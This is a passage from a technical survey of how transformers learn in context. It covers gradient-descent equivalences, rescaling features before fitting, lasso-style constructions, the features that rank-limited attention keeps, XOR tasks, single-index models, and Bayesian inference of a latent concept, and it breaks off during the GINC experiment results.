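At $w = 0$ the gradient is $-r$, so one gradient descent step of size $\eta$ gives $w = \eta r$ and the prediction $\eta\,x_\star^\top r$. The attention layer with $U = \eta I$ makes the same prediction. So for a single step from zero, "the model does gradient descent" and "the model weights each feature by its correlation with the label" describe the same calculation.

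Gradient descent and the tally first differ at the second step, where gradient descent gives $w = 2\eta r - \eta^2 C r$. Here $C = \frac1n\sum_i x_i x_i^\top$ measures how the features vary together. The tally has no $C$ term because it scores each feature separately.

The gradient-descent account dates to *What Learning Algorithm Is In-Context Learning?* (Akyürek, Schuurmans and colleagues, 2022), which proved that a fixed number of layers can compute the prediction that results from a gradient step on one demonstration, using vectors whose size grows in proportion to $d$. A second construction updates the exact solution of ridge regression (least squares with a penalty on large weights) to include one more demonstration, and needs vectors whose size grows with $d^2$.

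They also trained a 16-layer transformer on noiseless linear problems with eight features and compared its predictions with those of standard methods. The predictions closely matched those of ordinary least squares, and matched those of one gradient step much less well. Least squares also corrects for correlations among the features, so weighting each feature only by its correlation with the label doesn't describe that network. The best-matching method changed with the depth of the network and the noise in the data.

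Describing a computation as gradient descent can also be uninformative. Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Learning without training*, show that linear attention with suitable weights performs exactly one gradient step on the squared error over all the demonstrations. But they also point out that one can rewrite any sequence of additive updates as gradient descent on some loss, so this description is informative only if the loss is related to the task. *Why Transformers Struggle with Distribution-Independent In-Context Learning* (2025) also derives the one-step equivalence, but warns against treating it as an explanation of how practical transformers learn in context, because such transformers violate the equivalence's assumptions.

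### Rescaling before fitting

Chen, Zhao and Zou (2024), in *How Transformers Utilize Multi-Head Attention in In-Context Learning?*, combine the two ideas. Their task is sparse linear regression, in which the label is a weighted sum of at most $s$ of the $d$ features plus noise of variance $\sigma^2$. The algorithm they propose has two stages:

1. The first layer estimates each correlation, $\hat r_j = \frac1n\sum_i x_{ij}y_i$, and multiplies feature $j$ by it in every demonstration and in the query.
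2. The later layers run gradient descent from zero on the rescaled features, one step per layer.

For the first stage, they use one attention head per feature. The input embedding arranges each vector into $d$ blocks, and block $j$ holds the feature value $x_j$, the label and an empty slot. Head $j$ uses the labels, divided by $n$, as its keys (what it matches against) and feature $j$ as both its queries and its values (what it looks for and what it copies). At position $k$ its output is

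$$\sum_{i=1}^n x_{ij}\,\frac{y_i}{n}\,x_{kj} = \hat r_j\,x_{kj}$$

which goes into the empty slot. A mask limits the sum to the labelled demonstrations. Each later layer needs only one head, which compares whole lists of rescaled features and updates the prediction.

After one gradient step, the rescaled feature $j$ has a weight of $\eta\hat r_j^2$. The feature itself already carries a factor of $\hat r_j$, so its total weight is $\eta\hat r_j^3$. In the six reviews, this reduces topic's influence from a third of sentiment's to one twenty-seventh. Rescaling therefore brings the soft vote closer to choosing a single feature, though weaker features keep some weight.

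With more steps, the features' weights grow at different rates. If the features are independent and have unit variance, each step closes a fraction $\eta r_j^2$ of the gap between a feature's weight and its final value, so the weight of a feature with a correlation of 0.5 approaches its final value 25 times as fast as that of a feature with a correlation of 0.1. The advantage of rescaling depends on stopping before the weights of the irrelevant features also get close to their final values. If there are more demonstrations than features, gradient descent eventually reaches the least-squares solution whether or not the features were rescaled.

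### How much the rescaling helps

Chen and colleagues measure success by excess risk, the average squared error beyond what the noise makes unavoidable. For independent Gaussian features with unit variance, and relevant weights of $\pm1/\sqrt s$, they prove the following for $n$ demonstrations and $t$ gradient steps:

| Method | Excess risk | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Rescaling, then gradient descent | at most of order $\sigma^2\left(\frac{s}{n} + \frac{ds^2}{n^2}\right)$, times logarithms | $n$ at least of order $t^2s^3d^{2/3}$ |
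| Least squares, ridge regression, plain gradient descent | at least of order $\frac{\sigma^2 d}{n}$ | $n$ at least of order $d$ |

The discussion after the theorem gives the second term as $ds/n^2$, but the proof supports $ds^2/n^2$. This term arises because irrelevant features, whose estimated correlations are not quite zero, each add a little noise.

With 1,000 features, four of them relevant, 10,000 demonstrations and noise of variance one, the upper expression is 0.0004 + 0.00016, or about 0.0006, and the lower one is 0.1, so rescaling appears to reduce the error about 180 times. However, if we allow a 5% chance of failure, the logarithms multiply the upper expression by roughly 11,000, to about 6. The condition on $n$ is also demanding, since it requires 6,400 demonstrations for one gradient step and 640,000 for ten, ignoring constants. The theorem shows that the risk depends mainly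 on $s$ rather than $d$ as the number of demonstrations grows, but it doesn't guarantee an improvement for a problem of this size.

The paper also claims an advantage when features outnumber demonstrations, where the other methods may do little better than always answering zero. In this case the condition can hold only if $d$ is at least about $t^6s^9$, which is about a million features even with one relevant feature and ten steps.

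Short prompts are harder still. With 16 features, four of them relevant, the correlation between each relevant feature and the label is truly 0.5 in absolute value. With ten demonstrations, the chance correlation between an irrelevant feature and the label has a standard deviation of about 0.3, even without noise, so at least one of the twelve irrelevant features will usually exceed 0.5.

### Evidence from trained networks

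Chen and colleagues found the algorithm by examining transformers trained on this task, with $d = 16$ and $s = 4$. The networks had three to six layers and up to eight heads per layer, and each training prompt contained 12 demonstrations. Networks with several heads usually had lower risk than networks with one head and the same number of parameters. They also did better than least squares and ridge regression when there were few demonstrations.

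To see which heads mattered, the researchers turned off one head at a time and measured how much the risk rose. In the first layer, it rose by roughly the same amount whichever head they turned off. In each later layer, it rose much more for one head than for the others. They then kept every head in the first layer and only the most important one in each later layer. After 60,000 more training steps, this pruned network performed almost as well as the original at every layer. This shows that one head per later layer can be enough, but the original network may have worked differently, since the pruned one was trained further.

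They tested the rescaling with a method they call preprocessing probing. They took the vectors that the first layer produced for eleven queries, fitted a linear predictor to ten of them by gradient descent, and measured its error on the last. Vectors from networks with four or eight heads gave lower errors than vectors from a network with one head. This result fits the theory, but any first layer that makes the regression easier would also produce it. For example, a first layer that wrote the soft vote $x_\star^\top r$ into each query's vector would do well, because the fitted predictor could output that value.

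Nobody checked whether the first layer's output contains the products $\hat r_j x_j$, or changed the estimated correlations inside the network to see whether the predictions changed accordingly. The networks can't have used the construction exactly as written, because it needs sixteen heads for sixteen features and they had at most eight. When Chen and colleagues applied the algorithm by hand, it did better than gradient descent on the raw features. This shows that the algorithm is useful, but not that the networks run it.

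A control in which all sixteen features were relevant provides more specific evidence. The theory predicts little benefit from rescaling in that case, and the advantage of having several heads was no longer clear. The layers also played different roles in decoder networks, where each position can attend only to earlier ones, as in most language models. The experiments are quite convincing evidence that the first layer works differently from the later ones, but the claim that it multiplies features by correlations remains a plausible guess.

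### A distractor that scores almost as high

Irrelevant features can also score high without any accident of sampling. Suppose the label is simply the sentiment, +1 or −1, but most film reviews in the prompt are positive and most restaurant reviews are negative, so that sentiment and topic agree nine times out of ten. Both features have variance one and their covariance is 0.8. The true weights are $w = (1, 0)$, and the correlations with the label are

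$$r = Cw = \begin{pmatrix}1 & 0.8\\ 0.8 & 1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1\\0\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}1\\0.8\end{pmatrix}$$

Topic has no effect on the label but scores almost as high as sentiment, and adding demonstrations does not change this. The soft vote is 1.8 for a positive film review but only 0.2 for the positive dessert review. With the best step size, 0.56, the two predictions are 1.01 and 0.11, although both should be 1. Conflicts between the features are rare, so the average squared error is still only 0.08, and a test on ordinary queries would barely reveal the problem.

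The dessert review still gets the right label, because 0.11 is positive. If a second distractor with a correlation of 0.8 also pointed the other way, the vote would be 1 − 0.8 − 0.8 = −0.6 and the answer would be "bar". Rescaling first gives 1 − 0.512 − 0.512 = −0.024, so the answer would still be "bar".

Later gradient steps can correct the error because they account for the covariance of the features. The table gives the weights on sentiment and topic for a step size of 0.5 and enough demonstrations to make the effect of chance negligible.

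| Gradient steps | Raw features | Rescaled features |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50, 0.40 | 0.50, 0.26 |
| 5 | 0.70, 0.30 | 0.76, 0.26 |
| 10 | 0.83, 0.17 | 0.84, 0.17 |
| 20 | 0.94, 0.06 | 0.93, 0.08 |

Rescaling favors the true feature at first, but the advantage is gone after about ten steps. Progress is slow because sentiment and topic disagree in only one review in ten, and only those reviews help distinguish them. For the same reason, noise gives the least-squares weight on sentiment 2.8 times the variance it would have if the features were independent. If the two features agreed in every demonstration, no number of steps could separate them.

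A single layer could avoid the problem if $U$ contained the inverse of $C$, since $C^{-1}r = w$. Training can store this inverse in the weights when features correlate in the same way in every prompt. A language model may well learn that certain features usually occur together, but a fixed matrix cannot correct for a correlation that arises by chance in one prompt.

Rescaling can also remove a relevant feature that later gradient descent steps cannot recover. If the covariance is the same but the label is $x_1 - 0.8x_2$, the correlations are 0.36 and 0, so the first layer multiplies the second feature by zero even though it has a large effect on the label. This leaves 64% of the variance in the label unexplained, whereas gradient descent on the raw features would eventually find both weights. Chen and colleagues exclude this case by requiring every relevant feature to have a correlation of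 at least some $\beta > 0$ in absolute value, and the number of demonstrations they need grows as $1/\beta^2$. They also trained networks on correlated features and found similar patterns across the heads, but the correlation between any two features was never higher than 0.29.

### Lasso and the choice of algorithm

The lasso, which minimises the squared error plus a penalty $\lambda\sum_j|w_j|$, handles the film and restaurant reviews better. In the transformer that Bai and colleagues construct, attention takes a gradient step, then the small network at each position moves every weight towards zero by a fixed amount, or to exactly zero if the weight is closer than that. The transformer repeats these two steps. With $\lambda = 0.1$ and a step size of 0.5, the weight on topic reaches zero after 21 gradient steps and stays there, while the weight on sentiment settles at 0.9.

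The lasso can also fail. Suppose the label is the sum of two independent features, and a third feature has no effect on the label but has a correlation of 0.6 with each of the other two. The third feature's correlation with the label is proportional to 0.6 + 0.6 = 1.2, compared with 1 for each of the true features, and the lasso gives it some weight.

Bai and colleagues prove that their transformer has an excess risk of order $\sigma^2 s\log(d/\delta)/n$ with probability $1-\delta$, once $n$ is at least of order $s\log(d/\delta)$. For four relevant features out of a thousand and a 5% chance of failure, this minimum is about 40 demonstrations, ignoring constants, compared with 6,400 for a single step of the rescaling method. The transformer needs only two heads per layer, but the number of layers grows as $1/\sigma^2$ when there is little noise. They also prove that a network that minimises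 the pretraining loss over enough prompts will predict about as well. Such a network need not run the lasso, since other algorithms could achieve the same loss.

Their transformers can also choose among algorithms in context. One method fits several predictors to part of the demonstrations, tests them on the rest, and combines those with the lowest error, using three layers for the selection. Another method first checks whether all the labels are 0 or 1, which a single attention layer with six heads can do, then runs logistic regression if they are and least squares if they aren't. In experiments with two noise levels, one trained transformer came close to the best possible error at both, which ridge regression with any single penalty could not do. Feature identification could therefore be one of several procedures that a model applies, depending on the prompt.

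In *On the Learn-to-Optimize Capabilities of Transformers in In-Context Sparse Recovery*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2024) reduce the number of layers by learning part of the algorithm. Each layer multiplies the gradient by a trained matrix before it shrinks the weights, and the error then falls exponentially with the number of layers. The matrices approximate the inverse of the feature covariance, which is the correction that would have removed the topic distractor. However, the proof assumes that the features are uncorrelated.

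With 20 features, three of them relevant, and ten demonstrations, transformers did better than standard iterative methods for the lasso. When the relevant features always came from the first ten, networks trained on such tasks improved considerably, while most of the other methods did not. Making the hand-built algorithm ignore the last ten features reduced its error almost tenfold, to about 0.07, close to that of the smaller transformer. The networks had apparently learned in training which features were worth considering. The feature-identification account needs this kind of preference to explain learning from a handful of examples.

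Several newer results extend the theory of sparse regression in context. *Transformers with Signatures* (2026) proves that an in-context lasso can recover sparse coefficients from time series whose observations depend on each other. The proof assumes that the features' sample covariances are close to their true values, so it doesn't cover chance correlations in short prompts. *Towards Theoretical Understanding of Transformer Test-Time Computing* (2025) turns the transformer's estimated weights into a hard choice of features by converting them to probabilities, sampling a few features from these, and taking a majority vote over repeated samples. *Transformer Learns Optimal Variable Selection in Group-Sparse Classification* (2025) proves that training can find the relevant group of variables, but this group is the same for every input, so the selection doesn't depend on the prompt.

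The construction in *Transformers Meet In-Context Learning* (2025) is closest to a language model because its features are nonlinear functions of the input. These features are built into the network before it receives a prompt, and a weighted sum of them with small total weight can approximate any function in a given class. The network then uses the lasso to estimate the weights from the demonstrations.

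## Which hidden features a model gets from pretraining and which it finds in the prompt

The constructions so far start from a list of features, with little explanation of where the list comes from. A network has limited capacity, so it cannot represent every property of its input equally well. *Why Larger Language Models Do In-context Learning Differently?* (Shi, Wei and colleagues, 2024) works out which features a single layer of linear attention should keep when it predicts $x_\star^\top U r$ from the correlations $r$ between features and labels.

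### Keeping the directions that vary most

In their regression task, the hidden features are the directions along which the input varies independently, with variances $\lambda_1 \ge \dots \ge \lambda_d$. Each pretraining prompt has $N$ demonstrations, and its labels are a new random weighted sum of the features. Shi and colleagues represent model size by the rank $r$ of the matrix $U$, which is the number of independent directions the layer can use. They prove that the best rank-$r$ layer keeps the $r$ directions with the largest variance, drops the others, and multiplies direction $i$ by

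$$v_i = \frac{N}{(N+1)\lambda_i + \sum_j \lambda_j}$$

For variances of 4, 1 and 0.25 and 20 demonstrations, the formula gives these weights:

| Variance | Weight at rank 1 | Weight at rank 3 | Share of the true coefficient recovered at rank 3 | Reduction in squared error from keeping the direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.22 | 0.22 | 90% | 3.59 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.76 | 76% | 0.76 |
| 0.25 | 0 | 1.90 | 48% | 0.12 |

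The direction that varies least gets the largest weight because its correlation with the label is small even when its true coefficient is large. As $N$ grows, $v_i$ approaches $1/\lambda_i$, the inverse covariance that would have removed the topic distractor from the film and restaurant reviews. With only 20 demonstrations, the best layer undercorrects, especially for the weakest direction. A layer that always predicts zero has an average squared error of 5.25. A rank-1 layer reduces this to 1.66 and a rank-3 layer to 0.78.

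Variance measures importance here only because every direction is equally likely to have a large coefficient, and a feature that varies little can still determine the label. Shi and colleagues suggest that words such as "positive" and "negative" correspond to high-variance directions and words such as "even" and "just" to low-variance ones, but this is an intuition they did not measure.

The extra directions hurt predictions when the label doesn't depend on them. The next table shows the errors given by the paper's formula for the same two layers, on test prompts with 16 demonstrations and label noise of variance $\sigma^2$. In each case, the label depends on only one direction, with a coefficient of 1.

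| Label depends on | Layer | $\sigma^2 = 0$ | $\sigma^2 = 4$ | $\sigma^2 = 16$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direction with variance 4 | Rank 1 | 0.44 | 0.65 | 1.25 |
| | Rank 3 | 0.65 | 1.05 | 2.26 |
| Direction with variance 1 | Rank 1 | 1.05 | 1.25 | 1.85 |
| | Rank 3 | 0.19 | 0.60 | 1.80 |

In the top half, the rank-3 layer picks up chance correlations between the labels and two irrelevant directions, so it does slightly worse than the rank-1 layer even when every label is correct. The gap grows from 0.20 to 1.01 as the noise increases. In the bottom half, the rank-1 layer cannot detect the relevant direction, and the rank-3 layer does better until the noise has about 17 times the variance of the signal. The result that larger models are more easily distracted therefore applies to tasks where the smaller model can already detect the relevant direction.

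### Noisy labels in Llama models

Earlier experiments had found that larger language models were more sensitive to wrong labels. Shi and colleagues ran similar tests on Llama models with 3 to 70 billion parameters, using five text-classification datasets and 16 demonstrations per prompt. They flipped a growing share of the demonstration labels and scored the answers against the original labels. The larger models were more accurate when no labels were flipped, but their accuracy fell more steeply as the share of flipped labels rose. The small models' accuracy stayed fairly steady and seldom fell below chance. Both base and chat models showed this pattern.

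This fits the theory less closely than it seems. Flipping every label adds no noise, so a linear attention layer of any rank would reverse its predictions. A small Llama model that keeps giving the original answers must be relying on what the label words mean, and the theory has no term for that. The theory fits partial flips better, because flipping a quarter of the labels halves each correlation and leaves the rest as noise.

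In another test, the researchers added an irrelevant sentence from a set of math problems to each movie review and measured attention in the final layer. The 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 attended mainly to the original review, while the 70-billion-parameter version attended to both sentences. This would be expected if larger models cover more features, but the test compared only two models on 100 prompts and measured only attention.

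Rank is also a poor measure of a real model's size. In Llama 2, each attention head compares vectors with 128 entries in the 7-, 13- and 70-billion-parameter versions, so the rank limit on each head is the same in all three. The larger versions may well represent more features, because they have more heads, more layers and wider residual streams.

### When neither feature correlates with the label

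Covering a feature does not help if the feature does not correlate with the label. Suppose the label is "foo" for positive film reviews and negative restaurant reviews, and "bar" for negative film reviews and positive restaurant reviews.

| Review | Sentiment | Topic | Sentiment × topic | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive, film | +1 | +1 | +1 | foo (+1) |
| Positive, restaurant | +1 | −1 | −1 | bar (−1) |
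| Negative, film | −1 | +1 | −1 | bar (−1) |
| Negative, restaurant | −1 | −1 | +1 | foo (+1) |
| Score | 0 | 0 | +4 | |

This is an exclusive-or, a rule that depends only on whether two features agree. When the four kinds of review are equally common, sentiment and topic both have zero correlation with the label, and more demonstrations do not change that. Least squares, the lasso and gradient descent on a linear predictor all give both features zero weight. These methods succeed only if the list of features includes the product of sentiment and topic, so the model must either already represent that product or compute it.

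The main difficulty with computing every combination of features is the space it takes. A thousand features form 499,500 pairs. If all features are random and reversed matches count too, it takes 21 demonstrations to bring the expected number of wrong pairs that fit the labels below one half, compared with 12 for single features. Nine more demonstrations are easy to supply, but the network would have to represent almost half a million more features. *On the Role of Transformer Feed-Forward Layers in Nonlinear In-Context Learning* (Sun, Jadbabaie and Azizan) finds that the dimensions of a single transformer block limit which nonlinear features it can use, and that a deep transformer can overcome this limit by spreading the computation over several blocks.

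Small transformers do badly on this kind of task even when there are few pairs. In *Understanding In-Context Learning in Transformers and LLMs*, Bhattamishra, Patel and colleagues (2023) trained transformers from scratch on prompts whose labels were the exclusive-or of two out of ten bits. Although there are only 45 possible pairs, accuracy was 53.7% at the end of a 140-example prompt, barely above chance. A nearest-neighbor rule reached 81.7%, and a feedforward network trained by gradient descent on the examples reached 100%. The transformers did reach 100% on conjunctions, where the label is 1 only if several chosen bits all have the right values, so each of those bits correlates with the label.

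Networks that scored features one at a time would show this pattern. But training may instead have failed to find a suitable procedure, since parity (the exclusive-or of any number of bits) is notoriously hard to learn by gradient descent. The networks could apply parity rules once they had identified them. When Bhattamishra and colleagues trained and tested the networks on prompts that began with a few examples chosen to identify the rule uniquely, the networks labeled the later examples perfectly.

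A model can learn a particular combination in pretraining if that combination recurs. *Transformers Provably Learn Sparse XOR with Polylogarithmic Parameters* (2025) proves that a one-layer transformer with two heads can learn the exclusive-or of one fixed pair in a single gradient step. The weights then store the pair, so the prompt doesn't have to identify it. Intermediate steps may also help a model learn a task in its weights. In *Learn Your Own Thoughts* (2026), a model trained directly on parities stayed at 50% accuracy, but accuracy became nearly perfect when training gradually increased both the difficulty and the number of tokens the model could produce before answering.

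Shi and colleagues study the exclusive-or with a relevant pair that changes from prompt to prompt, but they make the task easier by biasing both relevant features toward +1. The two are both +1 with probability $\frac14+\gamma$ and both −1 with probability $\frac14-\gamma$, and each of the two mixed cases has probability $\frac14$. Each relevant feature then has an average product of $2\gamma$ with the label, so the usual tally can find the pair. They require $\gamma > 0$ because the task is known to be hard without it. With $\gamma = 0.1$, this average product is still only 0.2, while an irrelevant feature's chance correlation with the label over 16 demonstrations has a standard deviation of 0.25.

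Once the tally has identified the pair, the heads compute whether the two features agree. The optimal network numbers the $d$ features in binary and assigns two heads to each of the $\nu = \log_2 d$ digits. For relevant features $\phi_i$ and $\phi_j$, these two heads together compute $|\phi_i+\phi_j|/2$ if the features' numbers share that digit and $|\phi_i-\phi_j|/2$ if they don't. Two more heads compute $\nu|\phi_i+\phi_j|/2$, and the output is this value minus the sum of the values for the individual digits. If the two numbers differ in $h$ digits, the output is $h$ when the features agree and $-h$ when they disagree. The sign is always correct because any two features' numbers differ in at least one digit.

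Eight features therefore need eight heads. The paper compares this eight-head network with a four-head network that is optimal when only the first two features count as important, and concludes that the smaller network concentrates on the important features. That doesn't quite match the weights, because the four-head network still gives every feature a nonzero weight. It also answers correctly for 16 of the 28 pairs, although only one pair counts as important. For the other 12 pairs it outputs zero, because it has too few heads to tell those features apart. As the theorem states, it lets through half as much noise as the eight-head network.

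A shortage of heads of this kind is unlikely to explain why small language models behave differently. Larger models do have more heads, but by this formula 22 would be enough for 1,024 features, and even the smallest Llama 2 has about a thousand across its layers.

### A fixed representation with a linear rule on top

If pretraining supplies the right nonlinear features, the prompt only has to determine how to weight them. Guo, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *How Do Transformers Learn In-Context Beyond Simple Functions?*, test this division of labor on labels of the form

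$$y_i = \langle w, \Phi(x_i)\rangle + \text{noise}$$

Here $\Phi$ is a random neural network whose outputs are the hidden features. It stays the same in every prompt, while the weights $w$ change from prompt to prompt. The best possible method computes $\Phi(x_i)$ for every demonstration and then fits $w$ by ridge regression.

Guo and colleagues prove that a transformer can do this with five heads per layer. If $\Phi$ has $L$ layers, the first $L+2$ layers of the transformer compute the features at each input token and copy them to the label token that follows, which then holds both the features and the label. The remaining layers run gradient descent on the ridge-regression problem. Their number is proportional to a factor $\kappa$, which is about 100 for a noise level of 0.1, so the construction may need hundreds of layers.

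The trained transformers had 12 layers and still came close to the best possible error, so their upper layers must solve the regression faster than the construction does. The overall arrangement was similar, though. Linear probes test whether a simple linear formula can recover a quantity from the activations. In these tests, the features became easier to recover through the lower layers and harder again in the upper ones, while the final prediction became steadily easier to recover. When $\Phi$ was deeper, the features appeared in later layers. In a network trained with a four-layer $\Phi$, they appeared at the input tokens in layer 5 and at the label tokens in layer 6, and the prediction began to improve from layer 7.

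Probes show that information is present but not that the network uses it, so Guo and colleagues also tested the upper layers directly. They took the layers above the fourth from a trained network, added a newly trained input layer to convert the format, and gave them ordinary linear regression problems. The upper layers solved these almost optimally. The input layer could not have solved the problems alone, because a single trained layer of the same kind did no better than always predicting zero. This is good evidence that the network contains a linear learner that does not depend on one particular $\Phi$.

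*Transformers Learn Nonlinear Features In Context* (Kim and Suzuki, 2024) analyzes the training of a similar arrangement, in which a feed-forward layer computes nonlinear features shared by all prompts and linear attention operates on them. Both papers support the idea that a model learns features in pretraining and finds the rule in the prompt. But ridge regression gives some weight to every feature instead of selecting among them. This works for 20 features and 40 demonstrations, whereas a language model may represent thousands of features and be given only six reviews. Every training prompt also depended on $\Phi$, which made it worth learning. When Guo and colleagues mixed several possible representations, the networks still did well, though not quite as close to the optimum. They sometimes appeared to fit a rule on each representation and then choose among the results.

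### Finding a direction in the prompt

A transformer can also construct a feature that it did not have before the prompt. Nishikawa, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Nonlinear transformers can perform inference-time feature learning*, study single-index models, in which the label is a nonlinear function of one direction in the input:

$$y = f(\langle \beta, x\rangle)$$

The function $f$ is the same in every prompt, but the direction $\beta$ changes, so the model has to extract $\beta$ from the demonstrations. Using a fixed list of nonlinear features to do this is inefficient.

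One example is $f(z) = z^3 - 3z$, where $z = \langle\beta,x\rangle$ follows a standard normal distribution. A fixed-feature method, such as a kernel method, computes the same nonlinear functions of the input whatever $\beta$ is, and then fits weights to them. To express $f$ for every possible $\beta$, it needs all the products of three input coordinates, so the number of examples it needs grows as $d^3$ for $d$ coordinates.

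Another limit applies to methods that can adapt their features but use the labels only through correlations. A correlational statistical query returns the average of $y\,\phi(x)$, to within a small error, for any chosen function $\phi$ of the input. The feature tally is an example, with $\phi$ equal to one hidden feature. The correlational statistical query bound, a lower limit on the number of examples that any method restricted to such queries needs, grows as $d^{1.5}$ for this $f$. The information exponent of $f$, which is the degree of its lowest-order component, determines this bound. Here the exponent is 3 because $f$ has no linear or quadratic component.

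The correlation between $y$ and $z$ is zero. Inputs with $|z|$ above 1.7 have labels with the same sign as $z$, but they are canceled out by the more numerous inputs with smaller $|z|$, whose labels have the opposite sign. However, a label can be greater than 2 only if $z$ is greater than 2, so averaging only the inputs with labels above 2 gives a vector that points along $\beta$. Correlational queries can't compute this average because it depends on a nonlinear function of the label.

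Softmax attention does something similar automatically. The vectors that it compares include the labels, so the weight on demonstration $i$ is proportional to

$$\exp(y_i/\rho)\,\exp(x_i^\top \Gamma x_\star/\rho)$$

where $\Gamma$ is a matrix learned in pretraining and $\rho$ is a constant. Demonstrations with large labels count exponentially more, which breaks the cancellation. Nishikawa and colleagues prove that the attention output then approximates a constant plus a multiple of $\langle\beta,x_\star\rangle^g$. The power $g$, called the generative exponent, is the lowest information exponent that any transformation of the label can produce. For polynomials, as Kuwataka and Suzuki (2025), in *Test time training enhances in-context learning of nonlinear functions*, explain, it is 2 if $f$ is even and 1 otherwise. A feed-forward network trained on the pretraining prompts converts the result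 into a prediction.

Nishikawa and colleagues also trained a six-layer transformer with the GPT-2 architecture on this cubic. The number of demonstrations it needed grew roughly as $d^{1.15}$, so doubling $d$ multiplied the required prompt length by about 2.2, compared with 2.8 under the correlational bound and 8 for fixed features. This is strong evidence that the network adapted to the direction in each prompt and used the labels nonlinearly. It doesn't show that the network used the mechanism in the proof, which covers a single layer trained with a special procedure.

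The error is guaranteed to vanish as the dimension grows, but not as the prompt gets longer, because the attention output also contains higher powers of $\langle\beta,x_\star\rangle$ that more demonstrations do not remove. Kuwataka and Suzuki add that in-context learning alone has difficulty when $f$ changes between prompts. They solve this by updating some of the model's weights using the demonstrations, which is no longer in-context learning.

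*In-context Learning of Single-index Targets* (Gu, Xu and Zdeborová, 2026) compares the two approaches. One network computes fixed nonlinear features and then applies linear attention. The other applies linear attention to the raw input to estimate the direction, then applies a learned nonlinear function. When three-quarters of the label's variance is linear and one-quarter is quadratic, with unlimited pretraining and $4d$ demonstrations for a large $d$, the paper's formulas give an error of 0.44 for the fixed-feature network and 0.30 for the other. The fixed-feature network's error stays at or above 0.25 until the number of demonstrations approaches the order of $d^2$.

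The fixed-feature network did better on tasks repeated from pretraining. After 1.2 million prompts from a pool of 24 tasks, its error on those tasks was 0.037, compared with 0.046 for the feature-learning network. On new tasks, the errors were 0.657 and 0.354, respectively. The feature-learning network can get worse when the prompt is longer than those in training, because its final nonlinear function assumes a certain amount of noise in the estimated direction. It also requires $f$ to have a linear component, the only part that linear attention can learn.

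Transforming the labels gives no advantage in the six reviews, because each label is either "foo" or "bar". Any function of a two-valued label is a constant plus a multiple of the label, so softmax attention cannot extract a new correlation by reweighting the two values, and the exclusive-or of sentiment and topic remains as hard as before.

### What few examples require

With two possible labels, any six reviews can be labeled in only 64 ways, so a model can draw at most 64 different conclusions from the labels, even if it represents a million features. Pretraining has to narrow down the features the rest of the way.

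We can estimate how much this narrowing contributes in single-index models. *Pretrained transformer efficiently learns low-dimensional target functions in-context* (2024) studies tasks whose directions all lie in the same $r$-dimensional subspace of a $d$-dimensional input. The model learns this subspace in pretraining, so the prompt length it needs depends on $r$ instead of $d$. For a cubic with $d = 1{,}000$ and $r = 10$, ignoring constants, a fixed-feature method without pretraining needs about $1{,}000^3$, or a billion, examples. Knowing the ten relevant dimensions reduces this to $10^3$, or a thousand, and the softmax mechanism could reduce it to about ten. Most of the reduction comes from pretraining, which itself needs a number of tasks that grows as a power of $d$.

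Narrowing the list of features also makes some tasks unlearnable. The rank-1 layer, for example, could not learn a task when the label depended on a direction the layer had dropped. If in-context learning works by identifying features, a language model should therefore need many more demonstrations to learn "positive film or negative restaurant" than to learn sentiment, unless pretraining has given it a feature for that combination.

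## Inferring a latent concept by Bayesian reasoning

In a Bayesian account, pretraining gives every possible task a prior probability. The demonstrations raise or lower these probabilities, and the model's answer averages over the tasks that are still plausible. Learning from a handful of examples seems to require a preference for some features over others, and the prior formalizes that preference.

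### Documents with a hidden concept

*An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (Xie, Liang and colleagues, 2021) assumes that every pretraining document has a latent concept $\theta$, drawn from a prior $p(\theta)$, that stays the same throughout. The concept sets the probabilities of moving between states in a hidden Markov model, a chain of hidden states that each emit a token. Short biographies, for example, often go from a name to a nationality to an occupation. A model can predict the next word more easily if it can infer the concept from earlier sentences, so ordinary pretraining rewards this inference.

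A prompt might consist of "Albert Einstein was German", "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian" and "Marie Curie was". Its examples are independent but share one concept, $\theta^*$. If the model has learned the pretraining distribution $p$ exactly, its prediction is

$$p(y \mid \text{prompt}) = \int p(y \mid \theta, \text{prompt})\; p(\theta \mid \text{prompt})\, d\theta, \qquad p(\theta \mid \text{prompt}) \propto p(\theta)\, p(\text{prompt} \mid \theta)$$

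The model's prediction is an average of the predictions under each concept, weighted by the concept's posterior probability. If the posterior concentrates on the task's concept $\theta^*$ as examples accumulate, the model's prediction approaches the one it would make if $\theta^*$ were given from the start.

The difficulty is that prompts are strange documents. Biographies rarely jump from "German" to "Mahatma Gandhi", and a wrong concept might make such a jump less improbable than the right one does. Xie and colleagues therefore require each example to contain more evidence about the concept than the jumps can cancel. For examples of $k$ tokens, their distinguishability condition is

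$$\sum_{j=1}^{k} \mathrm{KL}_j(\theta^* \,\|\, \theta) > \epsilon_{\text{start}} + \epsilon_{\text{delim}} \qquad \text{for every } \theta \ne \theta^*$$

$\mathrm{KL}_j$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence at token $j$, which is the average log ratio of the token's probability under the prompt's distribution to its probability under $\theta$. The left side is the average evidence against $\theta$ in one example. The terms on the right bound the misleading evidence from the abrupt start of each example and from the delimiter. When the condition holds, the weight of every wrong concept relative to $\theta^*$ shrinks exponentially with the number of examples, and the prediction converges to the best possible one. When some concepts are too similar to meet the condition, the extra error falls roughly as $1/k$, because concepts that are hard to tell apart also make similar predictions.

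The condition is hard to meet. The start term is $\log(1/c_8)$, where $c_8$ is a lower bound on the probability of starting in any given hidden state. With 100 hidden states, $c_8$ is at most 1/100, so the term is at least 4.6 nats. Even if the delimiter adds nothing, ten-token examples then need an average of 0.46 nats of evidence per token, and three-token examples need 1.5. The condition is sufficient for inference to succeed, but not necessary. The theorem covers only the limit of many examples, so it doesn't explain why six might be enough.

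### The GINC experiments

To test the theory, Xie and colleagues built a synthetic dataset called GINC (Generative IN-Context learning dataset). It has five concepts and 1,000 training documents totaling about 10 million tokens. Each hidden state combines one of ten entities with one of ten properties, and a table gives the token for each combination. The concept determines how properties follow one another, such as nationality following name.

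The researchers trained transformers and LSTMs (an older kind of network without attention) to predict the next token. Accuracy on prompts rose with the number of examples and with their length. With 64 examples of ten tokens and a vocabulary of 50, the results were:

| Network | Loss on new documents | Accuracy on prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer, 4 layers | 1.50 | 60.2% |
| Transformer, 12 layers | 1.33 | 81.2% |
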